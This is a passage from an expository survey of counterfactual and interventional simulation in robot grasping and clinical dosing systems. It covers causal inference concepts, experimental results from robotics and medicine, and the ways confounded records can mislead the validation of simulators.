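# Assurance and validation of robotic and clinical systems that reason through counterfactual simulation

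## How a machine decides by simulating alternatives

Counterfactual simulation means running a model forward under actions that nobody has taken, to compare their outcomes. Some robots use it to choose their movements. For example, a robot arm at a cluttered table can simulate a dozen or more ways of gripping an object, then use the grip that most often lifts the object in simulation. Similarly, some clinical systems compute how a patient would probably respond to each of several doses and recommend one. The model in each case is a simulator, which means anything that returns outcomes for a given state and action, whether engineers wrote it from equations or trained it on data.

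The purpose of assurance and validation is to find out whether people have good reason to rely on a system that decides by simulating alternatives. This is difficult because each decision reveals the outcome of only the action taken. If a robot arm picks up a mug by its handle, nobody sees what would have happened if it had gripped the rim. An engineer can often put the mug back and try the rim, but a doctor cannot undo a dose and give the patient a different one under the same conditions, so evidence about the rejected options has to come from other sources.

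### The decision loop

The systems differ a great deal in their parts but share a sequence of steps:

1. Estimate the present state from sensors or measurements.
2. Propose a set of candidate actions.
3. Simulate each candidate from the estimated state, usually many times over, varying whatever is uncertain.
4. Score the simulated outcomes against a goal and any safety limit.
5. Carry out the best candidate, or advise a person to.
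6. Observe what actually happens, and begin again from the new state.

A policy is any rule that a system or clinician uses to choose actions from observations. In systems that decide by simulating alternatives, the policy is the whole decision loop, including the simulator.

Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, worked through the first five steps for a two-fingered gripper. The input is a colour-and-depth photograph of an object in clutter. FoundationPose, a published neural network, estimates the object's pose (its position and orientation), with median errors of 1.9 degrees and 4.4 millimetres. The network returns one pose with no margin of error, so the researchers used its errors on similar training images to generate 16 plausible poses around the estimate. The software then proposes 16 grasps and tries each one on every plausible pose in MuJoCo, a program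 that computes how solid bodies move and collide. It repeats this under four settings of friction, mass and centre of mass, for a total of 1,024 simulated attempts per scene. A grasp's score is the share of its 64 attempts that lift the object. The system selects the highest-scoring grasp, but abstains if a calibration on separate scenes does not support a clear prediction of success.

Planning from the single estimated pose produced a successful grasp in 79.1% of 2,579 test scenes. Planning across the 16 plausible poses succeeded in 85.9%, close to the 85.6% that the same planner reached when Sarowar and Kim gave it the annotated pose. Extra computation explains only part of the gain, since planning from the single pose with the same 1,024 attempts reached 81.4%. FoundationPose, which estimates the pose in the first step of the loop, passed the usual accuracy test in 99.7% of these scenes.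 Its small remaining errors still spoiled grasps, because a simulation that starts a few millimetres off can produce a confident but wrong prediction. All the grasp outcomes were simulated in the same engine that did the planning, so the figures isolate the effect of misjudging the pose but don't show how often a physical gripper would keep hold.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind of planning on physical robot arms handling real objects in two laboratories. The system receives a photograph of the goal, samples 800 candidate movements and predicts the scene after each one, in a compressed numerical form instead of pixels. The candidates whose predicted scenes are closest to the goal photograph guide the next round of sampling. After ten rounds, the arm makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres, the camera takes a new picture and planning starts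 again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to compute. In a small sample of ten trials per laboratory, the arms grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25% of the time, compared with 15% and 0% for a system that had learned to imitate human operators.

The same loop can choose a drug dose. Critically ill patients often develop high blood sugar. Insulin lowers it, but too much insulin lowers it dangerously far. STAR (Stochastic Targeted) is a dosing system that intensive care units in three countries have used, and *Risk and reward* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The software uses recent glucose measurements and a mathematical model of metabolism to estimate the state, which here is the patient's insulin sensitivity, or how strongly their body currently responds to insulin. The candidate actions are combinations of an insulin rate and a feeding rate.

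Insulin sensitivity changes from hour to hour, so a second model, built from earlier patients' records, predicts a low and a high value for it (the 5th and 95th percentiles). The software simulates blood glucose at both values for each candidate treatment. The target band is 4.4 to 8.0 millimoles per litre. According to *Nutrition delivery of a model-based ICU glycaemic control system*, the software looks for the treatment that carries a 5% risk of glucose below 4.4 to 4.6, with as much nutrition as the patient can tolerate. Staff give the treatment and measure glucose again one to three hours later, and the software then repeats the whole calculation.

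Uyttendaele and colleagues tested the effect of less frequent measurement by letting the interval between measurements stretch to six hours in a simulated trial of 681 treatment episodes. Measurements fell from 12 a day to 8, and the number of patients with severe hypoglycaemia (glucose below 2.2 mmol/L) rose from 14 to 19. The count had dipped to 12 at four hours, so the trend is weak evidence on its own. One simulated patient shows more clearly how frequent measurement limits the harm from a wrong simulation. The patient's insulin sensitivity rose at hour 12. The three-hour version detected the change at hour 15 and reduced the insulin, while the six-hour version continued the old dose and the patient was severely hypoglycaemic by hour 18.

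Hospitals use related software for other drugs. In *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing*, staff entered critically ill children's age, weight, height and a blood marker of kidney function. The program estimated how each child's body would handle the drug, predicted concentrations and recommended a dose to reach a target. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 published studies of such software in everyday care, 11 of them on the antibiotic vancomycin. Clinicians mostly used it after measuring a patient's first drug level, when the program could use that measurement. Most studies that examined target attainment reported that more patients reached the intended exposure, and some reported less kidney injury, but Alghamdi did not formally assess the studies for bias.

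### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"What will probably happen?" is a question about association. Its answer is a probability, P(y | x), the chance of outcome y among cases where we see x. Suppose that an intensive care unit's records show higher glucose in patients on high insulin rates, because staff give more insulin to patients whose glucose is already high. A program trained on those records would correctly predict high glucose when it sees a high rate. But a clinician who reduced insulin to bring glucose down would do harm. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something affects both which action people took and how things turned out.

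"What would happen if we did X?" is a question about an intervention, an action set from outside regardless of the reasons that usually lead to it. The probability of outcome y under intervention x is written P(y | do(x)). In a driving example from *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates.

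In the strict sense, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case had we acted differently, and answering it uses the case's known outcome as evidence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a headache, where whether an aspirin will cure it is an interventional question and whether the aspirin was what stopped it is a counterfactual one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl placed these two kinds of question above questions about association on a three-level ladder of causation, on which answers at one level do not in general settle questions at the level above. Engineers also use "counterfactual" loosely for any simulated outcome of an action not taken, and mixing up the two senses causes much confusion about what these systems can do.

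### Structural causal models and the pushed box

A structural causal model is a set of equations precise enough to answer all three questions. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) gives the standard four-part definition: the variables the model describes, hidden factors from outside the model, an equation that determines each described variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value.

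*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the three standard steps for computing a strict counterfactual. Abduction infers the hidden factors from what happened, action changes the variable in question, and prediction recomputes the outcome using the inferred factors.

Take a robot that pushes boxes across a floor. A box travels a distance

d = 2f − u,

where f is the force of the push and u is hidden friction, which averages 2 over all boxes. The robot pushes one box with a force of 3 and the box moves 5. How far would it have gone with a force of 4?

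- Abduction: 5 = 2 × 3 − u, so for this box u = 1. It slides more easily than most.
- Action: set f to 4.
- Prediction: d = 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.

Without the observed push, the best forecast for a force of 4 uses the average friction of 2, which gives an interventional answer of 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. The associational answer can be different. Suppose warehouse workers push with a force of 4 only when a box looks rough, and the boxes they pick out have an average friction of 3. Then the boxes that we see receiving a push of 4 travel 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 on average. So the same force yields 5, 6 or 7, depending on whether the question is associational, interventional or counterfactual. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that a calculation with the action step but no abduction answers an interventional question, while one with abduction but no action step answers an associational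 question.

The box example is unusually simple, with a known equation and a single unknown. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) works through a slightly larger example with three variables, in which the observations again determine every hidden factor exactly. More often, many combinations of hidden factors fit what happened, so abduction returns a probability distribution over them and the counterfactual answer is a spread of values.

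Suppose that friction depends on the moment of the push and not on the box, so that we can't use the friction during a push of 3 to infer what it would have been during a push of 4. Any experiment that pushes each box once would give the same results as before, yet the best answer for our box would fall from 7 to 6. We could try to find out which assumption is right by pushing the same box again, provided nothing about it has changed, but a patient's night in intensive care can't be repeated. The University of Oxford's *Structural causal models* makes the more general criticism that these models can contain assumptions linking what happens under one action to what would have happened under another, and that no experiment could test some of them even in principle.

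Most systems labelled "counterfactual" perform only interventional inference. In *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that stacks blocks by simulating each candidate placement under sensing and placement errors. They explicitly treat each placement as an intervention, written do(·). The method completed 94.2% of stacking tasks in a simulated test environment. Cannizzaro and colleagues note that counterfactual inference would require extending their model to a structural causal model, which they leave for future work. In *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Cannizzaro (2025) likewise places planning and manipulation at the interventional level and explanations after the event at the counterfactual level.

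The interventional question is the right one for a system that only has to choose its next action, because there is no outcome yet to reason back from. STAR does infer a hidden property of the individual patient, which resembles abduction, but it uses the result to forecast the coming hours. Strict counterfactuals are needed to explain or attribute a particular event. Howard and Kunze discuss a collision between an overtaking car and an oncoming car that accelerated, where an investigator needs to know whether the crash would have happened had either driver acted differently. In medicine the nearest equivalent is replay. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a randomised trial in which each user of an automated insulin pump had a simulated counterpart, which was used to adjust pump settings every two weeks and to replay what-if scenarios. Blood sugar control improved over six months.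 This improvement supports the programme as a whole but does not show that any single replay was correct.

### Kinds of simulator, and what people use them for

A physics engine, such as MuJoCo or PyBullet, computes motion from the laws of mechanics. The block-stacking robot uses PyBullet. Physics engines can simulate situations that nobody has recorded, but they need shapes, masses and friction as inputs. Sarowar and Kim had to assume plausible ranges for mass and friction because their image collection included no physical measurements.

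Physiological models simulate the body as physics engines simulate objects. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes uses differential equations to model how the body absorbs insulin and responds to it, releases glucose, and takes up glucose from the gut. A virtual patient is a fixed set of values for the constants in those equations. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting* tested five insulin policies, from 100% down to 60% of the usual background rate, on 30 virtual patients. Each patient's body was identical under every policy, which no trial on people can achieve. A digital twin is a simulator meant to represent one particular real process, such as a single patient or machine, and how it responds to interventions.

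A world model is a simulator learned from data that predicts how a scene changes under a sequence of actions. The one Assran and colleagues used to control robot arms learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings, without any hand-written mechanics. This makes it fragile in ways that a physics engine is not. Errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, and it has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image alone, so the team manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same loop of planning, acting and replanning and trains the predictor on a larger dataset from several types of robot.

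Statistical outcome models predict the probability of a result directly, without simulating the intermediate motion. Sarowar and Kim trained several to predict from an image whether a grasp would succeed. The best of them chose a successful grasp in 70.5% of scenes, compared with 79.1% for the pose estimate combined with the physics engine, although the physics-based planner was given the object's exact shape and used the same engine that judged the result. A medical counterpart would be a regression, fitted to hospital records, that estimates the chance of survival under each of two treatments. This medical version is exposed to confounding because doctors had reasons for the treatments they chose, whereas the grasps in the robot's training data came from a randomised procedure. Real systems also combine types of model. STAR, for example, joins a physiological model of glucose to a statistical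 model of how insulin sensitivity drifts.

Developers use simulators to train and test machines, as well as to let them choose actions in operation. *SimRetract* (2026) describes training a robot to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open. Its developers generated 216,000 candidate grasps from the instrument's geometry, of which 5.89% passed physics trials in simulation, and the robot learned from demonstrations made from successful attempts. For testing, *GraspBench* (2026) runs competing grasp-generating programs through a fixed sequence of approach, close and lift in the MuJoCo simulator and counts completed lifts, with no claim that the results carry over to real robots. In diabetes care, as *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* describes, developers use the UVA/Padova simulator to test insulin-control programs against irregular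 meals, sensor noise and delays before any patient depends on them.

A flaw in a simulator has different consequences in operation, training and testing. In operation, it leads to a bad decision, though the next observation may reveal the mistake in time. In training, the error carries over into the policy and remains after the simulator is no longer used. In testing, it gives false reassurance, especially when the system plans with the same simulator used to test it, because both then share the error. Interventional correctness would prevent all of these problems. It requires the simulator's distribution of outcomes to equal the real one for every starting state and sequence of actions.

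Verification establishes that a system or simulator meets its specification, for example that the robot's program computes 2f − u. Validation establishes that the system or simulator is good enough for its intended use, for example that real boxes on the warehouse floor travel close enough to 2f − u for the pushes the robot will make. Assurance, as Zou defines it for safety, is the process of building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. Engineers commonly set out the justification in an assurance case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

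## Why simulating unseen situations is said to make systems more robust

A system is robust if it keeps choosing well when conditions differ from those in which it was trained and tested. A warehouse robot may encounter an unfamiliar kind of box, and a dosing program built from one hospital's records may be used at another. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) makes the usual argument for simulation, that a robot with a reusable world model can plan in situations it has never encountered and move between tasks without retraining. For models that predict in a compressed numerical form, such as V-JEPA 2, the paper adds the condition that this form must capture the causal structure of the task.

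Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The mechanisms that produce outcomes stay the same when circumstances change.
2. The simulator has captured those mechanisms, and not merely patterns in its data.
3. Its simulations reach the situations that matter, including rare and dangerous ones.
4. The system makes better choices because of the simulations.

Even an accurate simulator with wide coverage adds nothing if a simpler rule would have picked the same actions.

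### Stable mechanisms and differing hospitals

The box in the earlier example travels a distance d = 2f − u, where f is the force of the push and u is friction. If the robot moves to a warehouse where it has to push harder, the typical force and distance change, but the equation stays the same. A program that learned only typical distances would need new data, while one that learned the equation could predict the longer distances immediately.

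Predictions of this kind are also useful in medicine because hospitals treat similar patients differently. Suppose 40% of patients with some infection die without a certain drug and 10% die with it. Hospital A gives the drug to 90% of these patients, so 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% of them die. Hospital B gives it to only 20%, and 34% die. A program that learned to predict death from hospital A's records would assign a new patient a 13% risk, which is far too low for hospital B. A clinician at hospital A might also take the low figure as a reason to withhold the drug, when the figure is low only because clinicians there usually give it.

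In both hospitals, the death rate is 10% with the drug and 40% without it. A program that predicts the outcome under each treatment separately would therefore stay accurate if it were moved from hospital A to hospital B, or if doctors at hospital A changed how they prescribe the drug. This robustness is why counterfactual prediction appeals to people who build clinical software, although confounding makes the two rates hard to estimate from ordinary records.

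Mechanisms do change, though. Gripper pads wear smooth, bacteria become resistant, and hospital B's patients may be older, so the drug saves fewer of them. Advocates of causal models reply that a change usually affects only a few mechanisms, so a system that represents each one separately has little to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) examined this mathematically for pairs of variables in which one causes the other. A model with the correct causal direction adapted faster by a large factor when the change affected the cause, but in some situations where the change affected the effect, a model with the direction reversed adapted faster. Developers therefore have to justify assuming that each mechanism they rely on will stay the same, for example that the floor in the new warehouse is about as slippery as the floor in the old one.

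### What robust behaviour implies about causal knowledge

A learned simulator can predict familiar scenes well without capturing the mechanisms behind them. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examines planners that, like V-JEPA 2, choose actions by the distance between the predicted scene and the goal. Standard training does not make those distances meaningful, and the models' compressed representations mixed tipped cups with upright ones. Planning failed more often for more distant goals. At forty steps, it failed in 38–52% of trials in a task called Cup and 41–76% in one called Cliff, depending on the training method.

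One response is to build causal structure into the model. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module that arranges a world model's learned factors in a causal graph, and reports that the resulting model generalises better and makes more consistent counterfactual predictions than models without causal structure. A more ambitious response is to argue that any sufficiently robust system must have captured the mechanisms, whatever its design. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem to this effect in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

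In their setting, an agent observes some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a score, U, that depends on both the decision and the surroundings. A causal Bayesian network describes the surroundings. It consists of a diagram of which variables cause which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its causes. Someone then shifts the surroundings by intervening on some of the variables, for instance by moving an object or adding noise, and tells the agent what the shift is. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible:

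δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

According to the theorem, if an agent has zero regret under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, its choices alone are enough to work out the causal network for everything that influences the score. The result holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are finely tuned ones. It also requires that the best policy depend on the state of the environment.

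A small example shows how this is possible. A robot chooses between a firm and a gentle grip and scores 1 for a successful lift. The firm grip works only on wet objects and the gentle grip only on dry ones, so a robot with no regret uses the firm grip whenever the chance of a wet object is above 50%. We want to know what share p of objects is normally wet, but we may only ask the robot what it would do. We tell it that someone will wet the object with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, which makes the overall chance of a wet object

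q + (1 − q)p.

We then raise q until the robot switches to the firm grip. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. We can therefore work out, without looking at any objects, that a fifth of them are wet. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures and switching points to recover the whole network.

An agent with some regret gives a less precise estimate. If we allow the robot a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch at any point where the chance of a wet object is between 45% and 55%, and our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. In general, the error in the recovered network grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links can be missing from the network.

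Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without first experimenting on them, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that adapted as well as the doctor would need the same knowledge.

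The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe. The original version also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, so it covers a diagnosis but not a robot's push or a drug dose. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment. The assumption that the agent is told which shift has occurred is less limiting than it seems, because an agent that copes without this help has a harder task and must have at least as much causal knowledge.

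*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result that requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals and allows the agent to choose partly at random. One can use such an agent's choices to recover approximately what each action would lead to, which is interventional knowledge. Strict counterfactuals cannot be recovered this way, even if the agent performs perfectly on every test. In the pushed-box example, perfect performance would guarantee that the agent knows the interventional answer, 6, but not the counterfactual answer, 7.

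These theorems start from robust behaviour and infer causal knowledge. They do not show that a system that simulates alternatives will do better than a well-trained policy that does not. Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could calculate the model from the policy. The policy itself might be an ordinary neural network that turns observations into actions without simulating anything. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. In principle, either design can match the other, so the choice depends on practical matters such as how much data each needs, how quickly it acts and how easily people can inspect it.

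The theorem also assumes robustness, which an assurance case has to establish. A developer therefore cannot cite the theorem as evidence that a particular robot is robust or that its simulator is correct.

### Rare and dangerous situations

Good performance does not guarantee knowledge of rare events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue goals made up of several steps. Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals an agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If an action really leads to some outcome with probability P, the error in the probability one can recover from the agent's choices is at most

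√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error for an outcome with a probability of 50% is about 11 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the guarantee while treating a one-in-a-hundred outcome as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents, and agents that pursue only short goals, need to learn only the more common consequences of their actions. A high success rate would not reveal that an agent had failed to learn about a rare outcome such as severe hypoglycaemia or a dropped surgical instrument.

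Advocates of simulation can argue that engineers do not have to wait for rare events, because they can start a simulator in an unusual state, such as a patient whose insulin sensitivity has just doubled, and run it thousands of times. This is an advantage, but the results are only as good as the simulator is in that state. Known equations provide some grounds for trusting a physics engine or a physiological model. A learned world model depends on its training data, and its developers may deliberately keep it from simulating unusual actions. Assran and colleagues limited the length of the movements V-JEPA 2 could plan because large movements were unlike most of those in the training data. The planner also looked only one movement ahead. The robots were working in laboratories that were new to them, but the planner simulated only small, ordinary actions.

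### Evidence from robots

*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes an early test of counterfactual training in CausalWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a three-fingered robot moves blocks to match a goal shape. The system, CausalCF, learns in two stages. Given a record of the robot handling blocks, a neural network first learns to predict what would happen from an altered starting situation. In the process, it produces a list of numbers intended to summarise the hidden physical factors. A second network receives these numbers along with its usual observations and learns by trial and error to control the robot. The robot does not compare simulated alternatives when it acts, so the study tests only whether counterfactual prediction helps in training.

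He and colleagues trained four versions on a pushing task for seven million time steps each:

- a baseline with an unchanging training environment;
- a version whose goal shape changed in every episode;
- a version with changing goals and counterfactual training;
- the full CausalCF system, which also returned to counterfactual training at intervals as the robot improved.

The researchers tested each version under 12 sets of conditions, varying properties such as block mass, block size, starting position and floor friction, with 200 episodes per set. The score was the share of the goal shape that the blocks filled. CausalCF equalled or beat the other versions in 10 of the 12 sets. The researchers then gave the list of numbers from the pushing task to a new robot that was learning to pick up blocks. This robot equalled or beat one without the numbers in 8 of the 12 sets.

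The comparison does not isolate the effect of counterfactual prediction. The predictor learned from examples generated by an already skilled robot, in which both the block's mass and the goal varied. The version with changing goals alone had neither advantage, so some of CausalCF's gain may have come from more varied and more useful experience. All the tests were in simulation, and every version did worse outside the range of conditions used in training.

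V-JEPA 2's results are more persuasive because the robots were real and neither laboratory appeared in the training data. The robots grasped objects more often than with Octo, the imitation system, and completed a pick-and-place task in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. The difference was small on one task, carrying a box to a target position, where V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 75% of trials and Octo in 70%. For pick-and-place, people did part of the planning by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

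It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from simulating alternatives. Octo and V-JEPA 2 learned from the same robot recordings, but Octo had previously trained on over a million robot movements and V-JEPA 2 on internet video. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Planning each movement with Cosmos took four minutes, even with only 80 candidates per round instead of 800. The robot never grasped the cup, grasped the box in 20% of trials and never completed the pick-and-place task. Planning by simulation did not beat imitation on its own, and the results depended heavily on the simulator.

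Results from the 2026 successors are consistent with this. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed how the visual part of the model learns so that it retains fine spatial detail, and reported a 20-point increase in grasping success on real robots. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), earlier models misjudged depth and so closed the gripper too early or dropped the object on the way. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared V-JEPA 2.1 with a model that had learned from videos of hands touching objects, using the same controller and action-search method for both. The touch-based model grasped and lifted the object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for V-JEPA 2.1. It succeeded in 18 scenes where V-JEPA 2.1 failed, and the reverse happened in two. Since the planner was the same, the difference must lie in how the two models represented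 and predicted the scene.

Running more simulations can also stop helping. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that repeatedly adjusts its candidate actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. The tests used a simulated maze, so plans from each stage of the search could be carried out from the same 720 situations. The predicted error kept falling over 90 rounds of adjustment. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten rounds, then levelled off because further search exploited the model's mistakes. It ended at 23.4.

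In this experiment, the same world model still improved the robot's choices, but only when the candidate plans were close to actions the model had learned about. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to propose plans that resembled recorded movements. Given eight of these proposals, the world model picked the best one 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Given eight plans produced by the long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. When it chose from 100 proposals, with no further adjustment, the actual error was 20.2, lower than the search achieved at any stage the researchers tested.

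### Evidence from diagnosis

The best-known clinical comparison concerns diagnosis rather than treatment. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri compared two ways of using the same model of diseases and symptoms. The associative algorithm ranks diseases by their probability given the patient's symptoms and history. One of the counterfactual algorithms ranks them by how many of the patient's symptoms we would expect to disappear if we removed the disease. This is a counterfactual in the strict sense because the calculation works back from the symptoms that actually occurred.

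Richens, Lee and Johri illustrate the difference with an elderly smoker who has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients but is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, whereas angina could well have caused them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of emphysema is 30% and that removing it would eliminate an average of 0.2 symptoms in patients who have it. The chance of angina is 20%, and removing it would eliminate an average of two. The associative algorithm ranks emphysema first. The counterfactual algorithm ranks angina first because it scores angina at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and emphysema at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

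The test used 1,671 written cases, and 44 doctors each diagnosed some of them. The doctors were right 71.4% of the time on average, the associative algorithm 72.5% and the counterfactual algorithm 77.3%. This placed the associative algorithm in the top 48% of the doctors and the counterfactual one in the top 25%. The counterfactual algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare diseases. Both algorithms used the same disease model, so the improvement must have come from the change of question, not from better data. The study therefore isolates counterfactual reasoning better than the robot experiments do.

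But the study did not test robustness. The algorithms did not have to adapt to a new hospital or a changed population, and each written case came with a tidy set of symptoms and a known answer. Success at explaining symptoms also does not show that a system can choose treatments, which requires predicting how each treatment would affect the patient.

### Varied training as a rival explanation

Systems that never simulate alternatives can also become robust if their developers train them under enough different conditions. In randomised simulation, also called domain randomisation, developers randomly vary properties such as mass, friction and lighting during training. A policy that succeeds across the range has a good chance of succeeding on a real robot whose exact properties nobody has measured. After training, the robot runs the policy without simulating alternatives. Richens and colleagues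 acknowledge that systems without an explicit world model already generalise across many tasks. They trace the idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model.

The CausalCF experiment provides evidence for this explanation. The version trained without counterfactuals but with a goal shape that changed in every episode generalised better than the version trained in an unchanging environment. *La-JEPA* (2026) notes that developers of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, also add variety to the training data to make their systems generalise.

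*VLA-JEPA* (2026) compares its system with two rivals, π0 and π0.5, on a physical robot arm. The rivals did not try again after a failed grasp because their training demonstrations contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA had also learned from videos of people, who often do try again, and it reopened the gripper and made another attempt. The paper argues that this required only knowledge of when to regrasp, not additional knowledge of physics. An observer who saw only the recovery might have credited the robot with a better understanding of cause and effect.

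The two explanations are compatible. If the theorem of Richens and Everitt applies, a policy that performs well under a wide enough range of shifts implicitly contains a causal model, so varied training may be one way to acquire causal knowledge. There are still practical differences. If engineers learn that a floor is more slippery than they assumed, they can immediately change the friction in a planner's simulator, whereas a trained policy may need retraining if the new value is outside the range it was trained on. But a trained policy can act almost at once, while V-JEPA 2 has to plan each movement first.

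Clinical developers have less freedom to vary training than robotics teams, who can let a machine drop thousands of blocks under random conditions. Doctors cannot give patients random doses over the full range because some would be dangerous. Developers can randomise virtual patients instead, but any error in the equations that describe those patients carries over into the policy. Hospital records contain some natural variation in treatment, but confounding makes it hard to learn from.

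To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train two systems on the same varied data, let only one simulate alternatives before acting, and test both under conditions new to both. The comparison between V-JEPA 2 and Octo comes closest among the robot studies, but the two systems differed in their earlier training as well as in how they chose actions.

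## What it means for a simulator to be right about actions nobody took

A robot or dosing program that compares alternatives relies on its simulator for every option, including the ones it rejects. Checking the simulator's output against past records can make it look more or less accurate than it is, because people chose the recorded actions for reasons that may also have affected the outcomes.

### Interventional correctness

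Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, define what a simulator would have to get right. Let X₀ be what we observe at the start, and let a be a whole sequence of actions, one for each step. X(a) is the series of observations that would really follow if someone took those actions. X̂(x₀, a) is the series that the simulator produces when it starts from the observation x₀ and receives the same actions. The simulator is interventionally correct if, for every sequence a and essentially every starting observation x₀,

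distribution of X̂(x₀, a) = distribution of X(a) given X₀ = x₀.

If a hospital gave the same course of treatment to every patient who arrived with the same recorded measurements, some would recover and others would die. An interventionally correct simulator, run many times, would produce the same proportions of recoveries and deaths. The proportions would also match for plans in which each action depends on the observations so far, so interventional correctness is enough for a program like STAR, which chooses each insulin dose after a new glucose measurement.

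The definition concerns proportions within a group. A simulator that predicts a 40% chance of death for a group of patients is correct if 40% of them would die, and it does not have to identify which ones. Cornish and colleagues consider this the strongest guarantee possible for a random process.

Realistic output does not establish that a simulator is correct. Cornish and colleagues plotted real and simulated glucose values for two combinations of patients and treatment. The two charts looked very similar, but a statistical test refuted the simulator in only one case.

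Accurate forecasting is also a different property, as an invented example with 1,000 patients shows.

### A drug that looks harmful

Half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
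| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

If chance alone decided which of the equally ill patients got the drug, then the drug lowers the death rate by ten percentage points among both severe and mild patients. Giving it to everyone would lead to 200 deaths among the severe patients and 50 among the mild ones, or 25% overall. Giving it to no one would lead to 250 and 100 deaths, or 35% overall. But in the records, 34% of treated patients died and only 26% of untreated ones, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with.

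Now suppose the hospital did not record severity. One simulator predicts that 34% of patients die with the drug and 26% without it. It matches the records exactly, and its forecasts will stay accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. A hospital that used it to choose treatments would stop giving the drug, and 350 of every 1,000 patients would die instead of 250. A second simulator predicts 25% with the drug and 35% without it. This simulator is interventionally correct, but both its figures differ from the records by nine percentage points, so comparing the simulators with the records would favour the first.

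Machines can produce misleading records too. Cornish and colleagues describe a fleet of cars in which hard braking works well with new brake pads but causes a skid with old ones. The drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but nobody records the age. Hard braking therefore looks reliably effective in the data. A simulator that represents only cars with new pads would match the data, while one that represents the whole fleet would appear less accurate.

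### Why records cannot certify a simulator

If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could average the death rates with the drug, 40% and 10%, over the two equal halves of the population to get the correct figure of 25%. This calculation assumes no unmeasured confounding. Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that, in medicine, this assumption means the data include all the information clinicians use to decide on treatment.

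We cannot tell from the records whether the assumption is true. Suppose doctors withheld the drug from 100 severe patients because they looked frail, but did not record their frailty, and 70 of them would have died if they had taken it. The table would be the same as before, but treating all 500 severe patients would lead to 160 + 70 = 230 deaths, a rate of 46% instead of 40%.

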